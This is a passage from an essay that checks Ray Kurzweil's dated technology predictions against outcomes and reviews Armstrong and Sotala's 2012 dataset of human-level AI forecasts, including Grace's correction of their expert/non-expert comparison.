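| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year (2001) | 2011 | 2021 | 2021 | Not happening |
| Computer cables are disappearing (1999) | 2009 | 2019 | 2019 | Cables still common |
| Neural networks in wide use (1999) | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 | Already true |
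| Carbon nanotubes the main material for computing (1999) | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 | Chips still use silicon |
| $1,000 buys a brain's computing power (1999) | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 | Due about 2039 at the recent pace |

The first two predictions have missed their dates under both versions. Luu reports that in 2016 Kurzweil was still predicting unlimited life expectancy, but for 2029, which is 28 years after he wrote the original forecast instead of ten. Neural networks, however, came into wide use before the date in either version. Luu still marks that prediction wrong because Kurzweil joined it with "and" to a claim about genetic algorithms. The hardware forecast fits "half as fast" well, but only if prices keep falling at the recent rate.

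No single delay fits all five, so we can't correct Kurzweil's remaining dates by adding ten years or doubling the wait. The delays may depend on the subject. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed in 2020 that predictions about speech recognition and translation had started to come true, while those about hardware and biology had done much worse. If that is right, Kurzweil predicted software better than new kinds of hardware, even though software was the part of his forecast that critics attacked most.

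The defence also gets easier to make as time passes, because most of his predictions are about technologies that people would keep using once they had them. His score should therefore rise over the decades even if his dates are useless. To show that he was early by a predictable amount, his defenders would have to state the delay in advance and count any prediction that missed the new date as a failure.

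### Most of the predictions are about gadgets

Even a perfect score on these lists would be little evidence that computing power predicts intelligence. Only two of the predictions for 2019 on Luu's list compare the computing power of machines and brains. One is about the $4,000 device, and the other is that all computers together would match all human brains. Most of the others are about things like glasses, cables, cars, implants and teaching software. The volunteers gave their best average rating for 2019, 1.3, to the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue. The next best, 1.4, went to the statement that people would try to protect their privacy with encryption but privacy would remain a major political issue.

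Some predictions mention the brain but don't help test the link between technology milestones and human intelligence. The one that drew the most "cannot decide" answers said that people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own pattern of connections. Scientists already knew in 1999 that different regions have different functions, so marking this prediction true would credit Kurzweil for existing neuroscience knowledge.

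He correctly forecast that by 2019 there would be disputed claims of machines passing the Turing test, such as the one made for the chatbot Eugene Goostman. But someone who thought machines would never pass a valid test could have made the same forecast.

The hardware forecast is more relevant, but it can't test the link on its own either, because Kurzweil called understanding the software "even more critical", as AI Impacts notes. A better test compares the dates of the two milestones. In 1999 Kurzweil expected the cheap hardware to come about ten years before human abilities. If a computer wins his bet with Kapor before 2030, the ability will have arrived about ten years before $1,000 buys the hardware, if hardware keeps improving at the recent pace. He would be right about the ability, but the $1,000 milestone would not have helped to date it. This would not show that computing power is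 unimportant, because companies run their models on much more expensive machines. If no computer wins, the result will be harder to interpret, because the cheap hardware will not have arrived either.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Few of Kurzweil's graded predictions concern human-level AI itself, so it helps to look at other people's forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

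The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. People most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 forecasts classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the author's expected death.

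Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from other people's, but that conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Kurzweil and Moravec appeared in both groups because they gave reasons only some of the time. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. The 2014 paper on famous predictions repeats the faulty comparison, so the correction applies there too.

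Armstrong then grouped the forecasts by the author's field, separating researchers who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All forecasts | 36% | 22% |

These groups look quite different, though Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. AGI researchers are the most optimistic, perhaps because people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away still appears in the corrected data for every group except "everyone else". The data therefore no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference, but they don't show that experts are accurate.

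Counting failures is also biased, because until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can fail only by being too early. A 1970 forecast that AI would take 200 years would not count as a failure until AI arrived. All 15 failures in the data were therefore too optimistic, and they don't show whether pessimistic forecasts were any better.

Armstrong and Sotala also criticise forecasts based on hardware milestones, which they call "Moore's law hence AI". They argue that work people can finish by adding effort and money is fairly predictable, and their best example is the steady improvement in chips. Work that needs a new idea is hard to predict, which is why mathematicians seldom forecast when someone will solve a famous problem. A forecast based on computing power therefore needs an argument that building AI requires no new ideas, and they found that many forecasters never gave one.
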